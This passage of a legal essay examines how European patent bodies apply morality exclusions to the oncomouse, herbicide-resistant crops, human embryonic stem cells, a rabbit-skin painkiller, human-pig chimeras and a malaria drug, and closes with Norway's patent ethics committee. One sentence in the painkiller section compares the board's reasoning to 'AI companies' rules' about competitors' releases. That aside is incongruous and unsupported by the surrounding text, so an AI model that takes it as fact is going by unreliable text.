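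Derclaye also argues that a state sends inventors conflicting messages if it grants a patent on a polluting product and then prohibits its use. She wants patent law to exclude more polluting inventions and favour clean ones. Her point about conflicting messages is persuasive only if inventors treat a patent as a sign of approval, and the board's whole argument assumes that they should not.

### The mouse and the plants compared

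The EPO had been more willing to weigh possible risks in the oncomouse case. In 1992 its examiners counted the escape of mice as a possible harm without requiring proof that it would happen, though they judged the risk low. They noted that new technologies normally bring new risks and, in light of experience, they favoured a "careful weighing up" over a negative attitude. They added that danger alone does not rule out a patent, since inventions can arise from work on pathogens that must never leave the laboratory.

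The 2004 board did much the same. It had no evidence of environmental harm, which it said was "only to be expected of a danger yet to materialise", but it still considered how harm might occur. Escaped mice could spread the cancer gene by mating with wild mice, though the escaped mice might not survive as long in the wild. The board compared the chance of escape to that of zoo or circus animals and concluded that the environmental issue was neutral at most.

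The decisions can be reconciled. The mice were certain to suffer, so the boards already had to weigh harms against benefits and could easily add a speculative risk to the harms. The plant case had no proven harm to start from. But this means the EPO considers an uncertain risk more fully when it accompanies a certain one, which has little to do with how serious the uncertain risk is. The EPO demanded more proof of harm for the herbicide-resistant crops, even though they would have far more contact with the environment. Farmers would grow them in open fields, while the mice were meant never to leave the laboratory.

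Because the board did not apply a balancing test, Plant Genetic Systems also did not have to prove any benefit. Beaumont had written that such crops might well increase herbicide use and that there was no convincing evidence they would reduce it, but the board did not have to decide whether he was right. Harvard, by contrast, had to show a likely benefit from every kind of animal it claimed.

### A refusal in Poland

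The Polish Patent Office treated uncertainty in the opposite way. *Ethics and Patentability in Biotechnology* (Witek, 2005) describes an application that claimed a method of producing a transgenic mammal, but not the animal itself. Researchers would introduce genetic material into a fertilised egg or embryo cell and let the embryo develop in an adult female. The office refused this part of the application on grounds of public order, reasoning that introducing a transgenic organism into the natural environment could upset the ecological balance, with results "difficult to estimate".

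The applicant replied that this was "only a supposition" and did not lead to a definite conclusion of serious environmental harm, which is almost exactly the wording of T 356/93. The Polish appeal board still upheld the refusal. Witek, a patent attorney, gives neither the date nor the applicant's name and quotes only a short part of the decision. In that part, the office does not discuss how likely an animal was to escape or what use the method might have.

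Witek cites the two cases as evidence that European offices do not apply the exclusion uniformly. He adds that examiners have no training in moral judgement, and concludes that patent law is the wrong place to control technology. Yet the two offices largely agreed on the moral question, since both treated serious environmental damage as a reason to refuse a patent. They differed over which side should lose when nobody knows whether the damage will occur.

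Both answers are too blunt. A new organism's ecological effects are nearly always hard to estimate before release, so the Polish reasoning would exclude almost every transgenic plant or animal, and the EPO's almost none. An office could instead require objectors to show a plausible route to serious damage, then ask the applicant, who knows the organism best, for evidence that the risk is acceptable. The 2004 oncomouse board did something similar when it made Harvard's claims depend on evidence of medical benefit.

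## Human embryos: fixed prohibitions in place of weighing

Under the rule the European Patent Office (EPO) applied to Harvard's mice, a medical benefit can make up for animal suffering. The rule on human embryos makes no such allowance and bars patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". It is one of four prohibitions the EPO adopted from European Union (EU) law on 1 September 1999. Three months later, the EPO granted a patent whose wording appeared to cover the genetic alteration of human beings.

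### The Edinburgh patent

The patent, EP 0695351, belonged to the University of Edinburgh and concerned stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell. A laboratory culture of stem cells usually also contains cells that have specialised. The inventors added a gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, that works differently in stem cells than in specialised cells. Researchers can then choose conditions in which only the stem cells survive.

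The outcry was over the last of the 48 claims, which covered "a method of preparing a transgenic animal" (Spindler, 2002, *Current Patent Protection Granted for Genetically Modified Organisms*). Researchers would put the altered cells into a blastocyst, an embryo a few days old, and transfer it to a recipient. The embryo would develop into an animal able to pass the added gene to its offspring. The claim did not say "non-human", and the patent's description defined animal cells as "including human cells". Politicians mostly complained about cloning, but the steps in the claim come closer to another listed prohibition, on changes to the human germ line.

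Accounts of the mistake differ. Times Higher Education, a British magazine about universities, reported that the EPO admitted its officials had missed the reference to human cells during checking. *EU institutions react to Edinburgh bid to patent cloning methodology*, an article from the EU's research news service, CORDIS, attributes the mistake to a translation error. That explanation is hard to believe, because Spindler found "non-human" missing from the English, French and German versions of the claim.

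Spindler suspects that the university and the EPO both knew what they were doing. She points to the skilful drafting, since a patent on a method also protects the animals the method directly produces. But this explains only why the university claimed a method. It had little to lose by adding "non-human", so the omission was more likely an oversight.

In February 2000 the EPO admitted the error and expressed regret, but insisted that the patent did not extend to human cloning because the description did not support such a reading. Spindler replies that the description expressly included human cells. Under the EPO's current Guidelines, examiners should consider a possible immoral use only if the application specifically mentions or at least suggests it. Edinburgh's application would probably meet that condition, if the examiner noticed the sentence about human cells.

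The EPO had no power to correct the patent on its own initiative after granting it. Someone had to file an opposition, and Greenpeace did so on 24 February 2000. CORDIS reported that Frits Bolkestein, the EU's internal market commissioner, kept an open mind on whether the EPO had made a genuine error. Some members of the European Parliament wanted a review that would make the EPO publicly accountable. One of them, Lord Inglewood, said the researchers had applied in good faith and did not intend to clone anyone.

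Fourteen parties opposed the patent, including the governments of Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, church and anti-abortion groups, and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main public funder of research. Three examiners and a legal expert heard the case over three days in July 2002. The EPO announced the result in a press release, which Times Higher Education published as *"Edinburgh" patent limited after European Patent Office opposition hearing* (2002). The division removed human and animal embryonic stem cells from the patent on two grounds: the embryo bar and the ordinary requirement that a patent explain the invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out. The embryo bar covers only human embryos, so the division presumably excluded the animal cells on the second ground.

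The amended text dates from July 2003 and covers animal stem cells "other than embryonic stem cells", according to *Bioethics and patenting of biological material* (Fotaki, 2007), a presentation by a member of the EPO's biotechnology staff. Peter Mountford, the head of Stem Cell Sciences, which had argued for the original patent, said he was disappointed (Trudinger, 2002, *Euro decision disappoints Stem Cell Sciences*). The university appealed but withdrew the appeal during the hearing (China's patent office, CNIPA, *"Edinburgh Patent" Appeal Withdrawn*). The appeal board had limited that hearing to the technical ground because the Enlarged Board was already considering the moral question in another case.

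### Checks for sensitive applications

The EPO's president reported the Edinburgh error to its Administrative Council, which represents the member states. Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, told the UK Parliament in March 2000 that the council had expressed "strong concern" and asked for measures to prevent a repetition.

The EPO has a procedure of the kind the council wanted. Its staff can label an application a "sensitive case", or SeCa, if it might cause public controversy. In-house lawyers, public relations staff and senior managers then help to scrutinise it. An EPO official has described a network of specialised colleagues and a lot of internal consultation. Critics object that the procedure draws on too narrow a range of disciplines, and the involvement of public relations staff suggests it is partly meant to protect the EPO's reputation.

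Having more people read each application would make a mistake like the Edinburgh patent less likely. But the procedure starts only if somebody recognises that an application is sensitive, and the Edinburgh patent had "animal" in its title and the words "human cells" deep in its description. The listed bars had been in force for three months when the EPO granted it, but they didn't prevent the grant because the examiner didn't notice that they applied.

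In June 2000, Ingo Kober, the EPO's president, told journalists that patent law was no means of controlling technology that is dangerous or "ethically questionable". His remark fits the Board of Appeal's view in the herbicide-resistance case that regulators should control risky inventions. It fits less well with the EPO's decision in June 1999 to adopt a list of inventions that it must refuse on moral grounds.

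### The Wisconsin stem cells

The case before the Enlarged Board arose from a patent application that the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) filed in 1996 on James Thomson's embryonic stem cells. The main claim covered a culture of primate cells, including human cells, that would grow for over a year, keep their normal chromosomes, and remain able to develop into all three of the basic layers from which the body's tissues form. Thomson had not yet made such a culture from human cells. He did so in 1998 and, according to WARF, was the first to succeed.

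The application described only one source of human stem cells, an early embryo, which researchers would destroy to obtain them. WARF's claims did not mention this step, but the examining division still refused the application in 2004. The Board of Appeal then referred the legal questions to the Enlarged Board. The main question was whether the bar applies to a product that, at the filing date, people could make only by destroying human embryos, even if the claims do not include that method.

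The Enlarged Board answered yes in November 2008, in the European Patent Office's *Use of embryos/WARF* (2008), known as G 2/06. It rejected WARF's arguments as follows:

| WARF's argument | The Enlarged Board's answer |
|---|---|
| In medical usage, an "embryo" is at least 14 days old. | The legislators left the word undefined, and a narrow meaning would undermine their aim of protecting human dignity. |
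| The claims cover cells, not the use of an embryo. | The bar applies to the invention as a whole, including the only way the application gives of making the cells. |
| Taking a cell to start a stem cell line for pioneering therapy is not an industrial or commercial use. | Somebody must make the cells before using them, and making a patented product is commercial exploitation. |
| The legislators narrowed an earlier draft that barred all "methods in which human embryos are used". | They changed the draft to protect inventions that benefit the embryo itself. |

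The board reasoned that if it looked only at the claims, applicants could avoid the bar by "clever and skilful drafting". It also held that applicants could not rely on a harmless method discovered after the filing date to overcome the bar. It stressed that it was not ruling on human stem cells in general.

The ethicist Sigrid Sterckx and the patent attorney Julian Cockbain agreed with the refusal but not with the reasoning. They point out in *Assessing the morality of the commercial exploitation of inventions* (2010) that a Rule under the European Patent Convention cannot exclude more than the Article it implements. In their view, the board therefore had to decide first whether Article 53(a), the general morality exclusion, would by itself have ruled out WARF's cells. The board said it did not need to answer that question. The only support they found for the board's view of the Article was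 a 1984 journal paper about treating the human body as an object of technology. Their criticism is sound because member states must ratify changes to the Articles but not to the Rules, so the board should have explained why the Rule added nothing new.

### Brüstle and the definition of an embryo

Three years later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German patent owned by Oliver Brüstle. Arnold explains in *Case law from the Court of Justice of the European Union* that the patent covered neural precursor cells, which can develop into nerve cells, and a method for making them from embryonic stem cells. Brüstle wanted to use the cells to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The patent described ethical barriers to taking brain tissue from human embryos and presented stem cells as an alternative.

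Greenpeace challenged the patent, and Germany's Federal Patent Court declared it invalid to the extent that it relied on human embryonic stem cells. On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what a "human embryo" is, whether research counts as an industrial or commercial purpose, and whether the bar applies to a patent that depends on destroying embryos but does not claim their use.

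The EU court gave a broad answer to each question in 2011. It held that a human egg is an embryo as soon as it is fertilised. An unfertilised egg also counts if scientists have replaced its nucleus with one from a mature cell or stimulated it to divide without sperm, because the court understood that these eggs too could begin to develop into a human being. The bar also covers research that is the subject of a patent application, since a patent gives commercial rights over it. An invention is also unpatentable if it requires destroying embryos at any stage, even long before anyone uses the invention.

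The last point closed a gap that Sterckx and Cockbain had found in the WARF ruling. The Enlarged Board had asked how people could make the product at the filing date. An applicant who had destroyed an embryo could deposit the resulting cells in a public collection before filing, and others could then grow more without destroying another embryo. This "deposit loophole" might have favoured applicants who had destroyed an embryo over those who had not. In T 2221/10 (2014), an EPO Board of Appeal followed the EU court, although EU rulings do not bind the EPO.

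### International Stem Cell and unfertilised eggs

International Stem Cell Corporation wanted to patent stem cells derived from parthenotes, which are egg cells that scientists have activated chemically or electrically instead of with sperm. The question in its case was whether a parthenote is a human embryo. Under Brüstle it was, but a mammalian parthenote cannot develop to term because it lacks DNA from a father.

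In December 2014 the EU court changed its position. According to the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, it held that a parthenote is not an embryo if current scientific knowledge shows that it lacks the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being". National courts must decide whether it has that capacity. The court's test in 2011 had been whether an egg could begin to develop. The change partly corrected the science, but it was also a judgement about how much potential an organism needs before the law protects it.

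### No exception for medical benefit

Under the texts, medical benefit to patients cannot justify an exception to the embryo bar. The legislators wrote such an exception for inventions that make animals suffer, but for embryos they exempted only inventions that treat or diagnose the embryo itself. An operation that repairs an embryo's defect could therefore qualify for a patent, but a treatment for Parkinson's disease made from destroyed embryos could not.

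The judges read the texts in the same way. In the WARF case, some outsiders argued that the potential benefit to humanity justified a narrow reading of the bar. The Enlarged Board replied that it was neither necessary nor appropriate to discuss balancing that benefit against the harm to the embryo, because the legislators had decided and there was "no room for manoeuvre". In Brüstle, the EU court held that the legislators had meant to exclude any patent that could affect respect for human dignity. The 2014 ruling narrowed the definition of an embryo but did not make benefit relevant.

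### What the bar spares examiners

A balancing test would have required examiners to decide how much an embryo matters, a question on which European countries disagree. British law, for example, allowed licensed research on embryos less than 14 days old. Under the prohibition, the examiners in WARF's case had to find out whether the application described any way of obtaining the cells without destroying embryos, which is the kind of technical question they answer every day. The judges in Brüstle likewise said they did not have to "broach questions of a medical or ethical nature".

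The bar also keeps optimistic forecasts from influencing the decision. WARF told the Enlarged Board that its cells had "great potential for promising medical therapies". In the oncomouse case, the examiners had accepted a similar promise about cancer largely on the applicant's word. The bar meant that nobody had to judge whether WARF's cells would lead to therapies, but it also meant that even excellent evidence would not have changed the decision.

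Once the Enlarged Board had ruled, similar cases became easier to predict. The California Institute of Technology had applied for a patent on neural crest cells, which come from embryos and develop into several kinds of tissue. The examining division refused the application in 2003, and the appeal was on hold until the WARF ruling. A Board of Appeal dismissed the appeal on the same ground in May 2009, six months after that ruling (Agovic, 2011, *Restoring the Equilibrium within the Patent System*).

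### Defenders and critics

Representatives of the EPO's president defended the bar before the Enlarged Board as a rule against "the commodification of embryos". They argued that the legislators had settled a common European standard of morality, which the EPO had to follow. Some outsiders who wrote to the board defended a broad reading, saying that "circumvention of the prohibition would be easy" if the bar covered only embryo use that appeared in the claims.

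WARF denied that there was any such common standard, arguing that the member states shared no constitutional tradition against using embryos less than 14 days old for stem cell research. The academic lawyers Paul Torremans and Aurora Plomer have proposed a narrower reading, which would exclude patents on processes that repeatedly use embryos as raw material but allow patents on products derived from them. Sterckx and Cockbain describe and reject this reading.

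The EU's ethics advisers were more permissive about some of these inventions. Fotaki quotes a 2002 opinion of the European Group on Ethics, which found "no specific ethical obstacle" to patents on processes involving human stem cells, whatever their source. The group did oppose patents on unmodified stem cells, which it considered too close to the human body. Agovic complains that the EPO had not taken up requests to discuss ethics with the group, and writes that the WARF ruling let the Enlarged Board "avoid a discussion concerning morality and patents".

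The board did avoid the discussion, as Agovic says, but a fixed prohibition is meant to let officials do that. Elected politicians had debated the Directive for years, and seven patent judges had no better claim to settle the status of the embryo. It is not clear, though, that the legislators considered stem cells. Fotaki notes that neither the Convention nor the Directive deals specifically with human embryonic stem cells, and the EU adopted the Directive in July 1998, the same year Thomson first isolated them.

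### Definitions, drafting and age

Disagreement about embryos continued under the bar, but much of it shifted to definitions. WARF argued that "embryo" meant an embryo at least 14 days old, the German judges asked whether the term covered every stage from fertilisation, and the EU court defined parthenotes as embryos in 2011 and revised that definition three years later. People who disagree about the moral status of early human life have good reason to disagree about these seemingly technical questions too.

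Applicants also tried to draft around the bar. In January 2006, the EPO granted Brüstle a separate European patent with the proviso that the claimed method "does not include the destruction of human embryos". The claim could still cover the use of cells from embryos that someone had destroyed earlier. Opponents challenged the patent, and the later rulings made such a proviso much less useful. The judges could limit these tactics only by reading the bar broadly enough to cover steps that the applicant had neither claimed nor carried out.

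Another applicant claimed a method of taking stem cells from an embryo without destroying it, and argued that the WARF ruling therefore did not apply. Patent Docs' *EPO clarifies extent to which methods involving use of human embryos* (2013) reports that the examiners disagreed. They considered the overriding question to be whether the method had a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, which is the test for the exception for inventions useful to the embryo.

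A year later, a Board of Appeal put more emphasis on the destruction of embryos. In T 1441/13, it found that until 7 February 2008 no one had published a way to obtain human embryonic stem cells without destroying an embryo. The EPO therefore rejected stem cell applications from before that date but could allow later ones. This cutoff is hard to reconcile with the examiners' position, since taking a cell from an embryo uses the embryo even if it survives.

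The date moved earlier after the International Stem Cell ruling. Marks & Clerk found examiners accepting applications filed after 5 June 2003, when a document describing how to obtain stem cells from parthenotes became public. One examiner even accepted an application with a priority date in May 2002. An application from 2005 would have passed under the new date but not the old one, although the wording of the bar had not changed. The firm noted that the EPO did not seem to have announced the change in its Official Journal or its Guidelines. The bar was therefore less predictable than its wording suggests, especially for applicants without a well-informed attorney.

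Researchers meanwhile found a source of similar cells that requires no embryo. According to the patent attorneys Prüfer & Partner, the EPO granted a patent in 2011 on Shinya Yamanaka's method of reprogramming ordinary body cells, and upheld it in 2014 after an opposition. A list written in 1998 could not reflect such changes. It can keep a prohibition in place after the original objection no longer applies, and it can omit inventions that raise new objections. Examiners still have to apply the general morality exclusion to inventions that the list omits, such as the human-pig chimeras that the EPO later refused to patent.

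## Three recent European decisions on drugs and human-pig chimeras

Between 2020 and 2024, the EPO's Boards of Appeal ruled on three inventions that the four listed prohibitions do not mention: a painkiller made from infected rabbits, a pig with human blood, and a malaria drug that researchers found by asking people about their traditional remedies. The boards refused a patent on the painkiller because less harmful drugs were already available, and on the pig because the claims covered animals with human cells in their brains. They upheld the patent on the malaria drug. The complaint in that case was about how researchers had discovered the drug, and the board held that this was outside Article 53(a), the morality exclusion.

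### A painkiller made from rabbit skin

VanWorld Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, sought a patent on a painkiller containing an extract of rabbit skin. In *T 1553/15* (2020), an EPO board described how the extract is made. Workers inject vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccines, under a live rabbit's skin at 100 to 250 places. At the claimed volumes, a rabbit weighing 1.5 to 3 kilograms receives 10 to 100 millilitres of fluid. In the examples, the workers then feed the rabbit for three or four days. When its skin is "inflamed enough", they kill the rabbit, peel off its skin and freeze the skin for processing.

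About 200 grams of skin, roughly what one rabbit provides, yields only 5 millilitres of extract, enough for some 300 millilitres of injection. VanWorld counted this as a hundred doses, taken once or twice a day, so one patient would use up a rabbit in 50 to 100 days. The application also had a recipe for a "health food" that took the skin of roughly 6 to 11 rabbits per litre, and the board put an exclamation mark after this figure.

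The examining division had refused the application in 2015 on several grounds, but the board considered only morality. VanWorld argued that the EPO should refuse only inventions that fail the abhorrence test, and that its medicine passed. The board agreed that exceptions should be narrow, but held that the EPO must consider the article whenever an invention involves animal suffering. It used the balancing test from the oncomouse case. That case was about genetically engineered animals, and VanWorld's rabbits were ordinary, so the decision made the test apply much more widely.

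### Why the existence of other drugs mattered

The board was willing to assume that the extract relieved pain, although the application did not show it. But the extract worked through a known mechanism, and the board found "plenty of alternative medicaments on the market" with the same or a comparable effect. Those drugs involved less animal suffering.

So the board measured the extract's benefit by what it would add to existing treatments, a comparison that resembles AI companies' rules about what competitors have already released. A patient might well get relief from the extract but could get the same relief from another drug, so the extract added very little benefit. The rabbits, however, would suffer only because of the extract. Because the benefit was so small, the board didn't have to measure the rabbits' suffering, a task the 2004 oncomouse board had called effectively impossible.

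VanWorld replied that there was no other way to make the extract. The board accepted that this might be true but said there were alternatives to the extract itself. Whether an invention has a substitute therefore depends on how one describes the need. Many drugs relieve back pain, so the extract has substitutes unless the need is for that particular extract. In the oncomouse case, the alternatives at issue had been other research methods, not other products.

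The board's broader description is more sensible, since patients want pain relief and do not care whether it comes from rabbit skin. But if the description is too broad, almost any new drug would count as having a substitute. Patients who do badly on one painkiller may do better on another, even a closely related one. An applicant with trial results from such patients would have had a much better case than VanWorld, which only asserted that its product differed from other painkillers.

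The evidence about substitutes was thin. The board did not name any of the alternative drugs or cite a study comparing them with the extract. Its finding is probably right, but it rests less on any investigation than on the applicant VanWorld's own admission that the mechanisms were known and that alternative compounds were on the market.

The board also distinguished the rabbits from Harvard's mice, which had opened up new research while harming "a limited number of animals". Rabbits would suffer every time VanWorld made its product, so the harm would grow with sales. The difference is real, but the board was generous to Harvard, since researchers can keep breeding the mice for as long as they find them useful.

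VanWorld had filed five fallback sets of claims. One specified Japanese white rabbits, and others covered only medical uses. All five failed because each still required workers to infect and kill rabbits in the same way. Harvard could save its patent by giving up squirrels and beavers, but VanWorld's invention had no harmless part that it could claim instead.

The refusal probably didn't spare any rabbits. VanWorld's evidence about doses included the leaflet and packaging of a product called Analgecine, so a medicine of this kind seems to have been on sale already. Without a patent, competitors could make the extract too.

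### Growing human blood vessels in a pig

The University of Minnesota wanted to grow human blood and blood vessels in pigs for use in transplants. The board explained the method in the EPO's *T 1553/22* (2024):

1. Scientists disable both copies of a gene called ETV2 in a pig cell. An embryo without this gene cannot form blood or blood vessels.
2. They move the cell's nucleus into a pig egg that has lost its own nucleus, and stimulate the egg to grow into a blastocyst, or early embryo.
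3. They add human stem cells, which have a working ETV2 gene.
4. They implant the blastocyst in a sow. The human cells fill the gap, and the resulting piglet has human blood and blood vessels.

The third step raises a problem because the human stem cells, like the inner cells of the blastocyst they join, can still develop into any tissue of the body. Disabling ETV2 creates a gap for the human cells to fill, but it does not prevent them from settling elsewhere. Some might become brain cells, and others might become germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, so the animal could pass on human traits.

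The university's claims covered the blastocyst, the pig and the method. They did not limit the number of human cells or exclude animals with human cells in the brain or germ line. The university seems to have known of the problem, because it noted in its application that one type of embryo dies within eight weeks, which removed the concern of "inadvertently giving birth to undesired human-porcine chimeras".

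### How the board extended the bar

Recital 38, in the preamble to the Biotechnology Directive, excludes processes that offend against human dignity, "such as" making chimeras from human and animal germ cells or totipotent cells. Minnesota's method mainly used pluripotent cells. These can form any tissue of the body but not the placenta, so unlike totipotent cells, they cannot grow into a complete organism on their own. The university argued that the recital did not cover pluripotent cells and that the EPO should read exclusions narrowly.

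The board conceded that Recital 38 did not apply directly, but pointed out that the words "such as" introduce examples, not a complete list. It reasoned that the chimeras named in the recital would offend human dignity because human cells might enter the brain or the germ line and produce an animal with "human or human-like capabilities". Pluripotent cells can also become brain cells and germ cells, so the board concluded that the same reason applied to Minnesota's pigs. The Enlarged Board had already held that exclusions are not automatically read narrowly and that their purpose comes first.

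The weak step in the board's argument is its account of Recital 38's purpose. The recital gives no reason beyond human dignity, so the board had to supply one. It considered the wording clear and therefore declined to consult the drafting records, which might have shown what worried the legislators. But another explanation fits the wording at least as well. A totipotent human cell could grow into a human being, and the legislators may have objected to using such a cell as raw material for an animal. If so, they distinguished totipotent from pluripotent cells deliberately, and Recital 38 did not exclude the university's invention. The board's worry about a pig with a human-like mind is reasonable, but it applies whatever cells scientists use, so it fits the general exclusion better than Recital 38.

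### A realistic possibility was enough

The university said that nobody had ever produced a chimera with human cells in its brain or germ line, and that the EPO needed established facts. The board replied that the legal question was whether the claimed method might produce such an animal. It relied mainly on these scientific papers:

- Kobayashi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the technique does not exclude stem cells from becoming brain or germ cells. They tested a way of steering mouse stem cells towards other organs.
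- Hashimoto and colleagues removed two genes from mouse stem cells in 2019 to keep them out of the brain and germ line. They thought human-like intelligence in mice unlikely but could not completely rule it out.
- Some of Minnesota's own inventors reported in 2021 that they had found no human cells outside the intended tissues. They added that researchers would have to check this again for every organ, host species and type of stem cell.

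The university's own evidence also counted against it. In a 2017 study, Wu and colleagues injected ten human cells into each pig blastocyst and found anywhere from none to 30 two days later, which the board took as a sign of how unpredictable the human cells were. In some of the pig embryos in that study, human cells also formed several cell types. Another paper was more helpful to the university because it stated confidently that pigs with human characteristics would never result. But it predicted that very few human cells would survive in the pig, and the board noted that the patent claims set no limit on the number.

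The papers showed that scientists took the possibility of a pig with human brain cells seriously enough to work on preventing it. The evidence did not prove that such a pig would be born, let alone that it would think like a person. The board found, on the balance of probabilities, that human cells in the brain or germ line were "a realistic possibility rather than only a hypothetical one". So the board had to find it more likely than not that there was a real chance of the harm, but the harm itself could be improbable.

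Greenpeace had to prove much more in the herbicide-resistance case, where warnings from scientists were not enough. Under the 2024 standard, weeds acquiring resistance might well have counted as a realistic possibility. The EPO therefore demands less proof of a harm it can connect to a listed prohibition than of one under the general exclusion, even if the second harm is more likely.

Once the board had found a realistic possibility, the university had to prove that it had avoided the risk. It cited ways of modifying human cells to keep them out of unwanted organs, but the papers on these dated from 2023 and 2024, years after the application's relevant date in 2016. The claims also did not require any such technique. *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk* (2025), a commentary on the patent law blog IPKat, also ties the refusal to the breadth of the claims.

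The board left open whether the university could have patented pigs without human cells in the brain or germ line. By the time of the appeal, it was probably too late to write a convincing claim of that kind, because the application described no way of keeping human cells out and an applicant may not add new technical content after filing. The university needed to deal with the risk before 2016, when Kobayashi's work was already public. But a technique tested with mouse cells might not have worked with human cells in a pig.

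### No weight for medical benefit

Under the Directive's rule on genetically modified animals, the examining division had weighed the medical benefit of Minnesota's pigs against the animals' suffering and found in the university's favour. It still refused the application on grounds of human dignity. On appeal, the university stressed that the invention could be a first step towards repairing and replacing human organs, and asked the board to weigh this against the ethical concerns.

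The board said it recognised the importance of the invention, but gave the medical benefit no weight. It called balancing tests "irrelevant" to inventions that offend against human dignity as such, and repeated the Enlarged Board's statement in the Wisconsin stem cell case that there was no room for manoeuvre. It also gave no weight to the argument that regulators, not patent offices, should control such research.

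This part of the decision is hard to defend. In the stem cell case the legislators had already made the choice, but not for pluripotent cells. The board added those cells to the prohibition by analogy, then treated the enlarged prohibition as if the legislators had written it. If it had used the general exclusion instead, it might still have refused claims this broad, but it would have had to explain why the risk of a pig with human-like abilities outweighed the value of the transplants.

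### A malaria drug and traditional knowledge

In 2001, French researchers surveyed 117 people from several communities in French Guiana about traditional malaria remedies and collected 45 recipes using 27 plant species. They then isolated simalikalactone E, a molecule active against malaria, from the leaves of one plant, *Quassia amara*. The EPO's record of the case lists the Institut de Recherche pour le Développement, a French public research body, as the owner of the resulting patent. Two individuals and the Fondation Danielle Mitterrand – France Libertés opposed the patent.

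The opponents said that the researchers had deceived the communities. According to the opponents, the researchers had not properly explained the project or the patent application, had not obtained consent to use the communities' knowledge, and had not arranged for the communities to share in the benefits. The opponents also said that the institute had confirmed in press articles that consent was lacking.

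In the EPO's *T 2510/18* (2024), the board accepted the history of the research as fact because the institute did not dispute it, but made no finding on the alleged deception. The board held that even if the researchers had behaved as the opponents described, their conduct would be irrelevant under Article 53(a), which concerns the commercial exploitation of an invention and not how someone discovered it. To exploit this invention, a company only has to isolate the molecule from the plant and give it to patients. The board saw nothing immoral in that and noted the great need for new malaria drugs.

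The board's reading follows the wording of the article and earlier case law. The EPO's *Article 53(a) EPC* summarises a case about a gene linked to breast cancer, in which a board held that applicants need not prove that cell donors had consented to commercial use or agreed on a share of the benefits. That board cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the Biotechnology Directive concerns only the grant of patents, not research beforehand or use afterwards.

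The opponents' best argument came from the Wisconsin stem cell case, in which the Enlarged Board had looked beyond the claims to the destruction of embryos. The board replied that making the claimed cells had required destroying embryos, whereas the malaria drug can be extracted without deceiving anyone. This distinction is complicated by the fact that past conduct can count at the EPO. According to the EPO's *Breaches of "ordre public" or morality*, the board in T 2221/10 applied the embryo bar even to publicly available stem cell lines.

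The two decisions are consistent if what matters is whether the product still depends physically on the earlier wrong. Every cell in such a line descends from a destroyed embryo, but the molecule in a *Quassia* leaf would exist without the survey. This test is awkward for knowledge obtained unfairly. Once researchers know which plant to study, they can use that knowledge indefinitely without repeating the wrong, so the wrong will almost never affect the patent.

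The board was too quick to say that none of the opponents' allegations concerned commercial exploitation. The opponents had also argued that exploiting the patent would damage trust between the communities and scientists, and would let the institute stop people from preparing their own leaf remedies. The board agreed that the patent covered any preparation containing the molecule, including traditional ones, but it dealt with the threat to those remedies only when it considered whether the molecule was new. It held that earlier publications about the remedies had not disclosed the molecule, and that any right of the communities to continue an existing use was a matter for national law.

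## Norway's ethics committee: who is competent to judge

Patent examiners and patent judges made most of the decisions described so far, and critics have long doubted that they are the right people to do so. In *Biotechnology Patents, Markets and Morality*, Drahos (1999) argues that patent attorneys, patent officials and other specialists form a community that in practice settles among itself what the words of a statute mean. Its members share technical expertise and a general belief in patents. They interpret words like "morality" on the assumption that any exception to patenting is narrow, so few patents are at risk.

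Drahos attributes this more to the examiners' position than to the examiners themselves. Patent offices depend on fees and want their large customers to return. The United States, Europe and Japan also compete for research investment, and an office that tightened its rules would fear driving that investment elsewhere. If he is right, teaching examiners moral philosophy would change little. As evidence, he cites the oncomouse, which received a patent both in Europe, which has a morality exclusion, and in the United States, which does not. One case is weak evidence, though, and the European Patent Office (EPO) has since narrowed that patent to mice and refused several other inventions on moral grounds.

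McMahon thinks that technical panels treat ethics lightly, and that their members' background matters most where the legal text leaves room for judgement. She contrasts the EPO with the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges come from every field of law and have probably dealt more with human rights, though they know less about patents. The stem cell cases fit her account, because the embryo bar left little room for judgement and the two institutions reached similarly strict results. But the human-pig chimera case is evidence against her view that technical panels treat ethics lightly, because a board with a technical majority applied a prohibition more broadly than its wording required.

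Examiners can also reply that they apply a legal standard and need no moral theory to do it. Jurors, for example, decide whether a driver was careless without studying ethics. Under the ban on embryo patents, examiners mostly face technical questions, and better moral reasoning would not have prevented the Edinburgh error.

This reply works less well for the other two tests. The balancing test requires deciding how much benefit justifies how much suffering, and technical training does not help with that. The abhorrence test requires a judgement about public feeling, on which examiners know no more than anyone else, and the EPO's boards have discouraged the use of polls. Drahos accepts that polls mostly record attitudes, meaning opinions about particular things. But social scientists can also study values, the more general beliefs behind those opinions, and he cites research that finds them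 stable and widely shared. He wanted tribunals to consult such research instead of guessing. But widely shared values conflict. Most people want both to cure cancer and to spare animals, and the oncomouse case required a choice between the two.

Drahos also proposed a special Ethics Board at the EPO, with members from different backgrounds and a right of appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. Norway's ethics committee was a more modest attempt.

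### An outside committee for doubtful cases

Norway is outside the EU but applies much of its law, and in February 2004 it brought the Biotechnology Directive into its Patents Act. Patents on living material were controversial there, and *Interesse- og verdikonflikter i skjæringspunktet mellom patentetikk og forskningsetikk* (Hanssen, 2019) describes a set of countermeasures that came with the change. One was the Ethics Committee in Patent Cases (Patentnemnda), which may consider inventions in any field. According to *Patentnemnd uten portefølje* (2008), the committee's study of its own role, Norway's association of patent engineers had objected to the plan, arguing that the patent office could already consult other expert bodies and that a new committee might delay applications.

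The procedure is in sections 92 to 95 of the Norwegian Patent Regulations. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes an English translation of the version in force on 1 January 2015:

1. If the patent office is in doubt whether the morality exclusion rules out a patent, or makes an existing one invalid, it must ask the committee for advice. It does so in writing and gives its reasons.
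2. The parties receive a copy and have one month to send the committee their comments.
3. All five members consider the case, unless the chair decides that three are enough. They try to agree on a joint statement, with reasons.
4. The parties receive the statement and have another month to comment, this time to the patent office.

The Patents Act gives the committee three months for its advice. The office then decides, and it is free to disagree.

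The Ministry of Education and Research appoints the committee's members, each with a personal deputy, after nominations from Norway's National Committees for Research Ethics. Members serve four-year terms, with no more than two in a row. The committee is attached to the national committee for research ethics in science and technology, so the patent office has no role in choosing its members.

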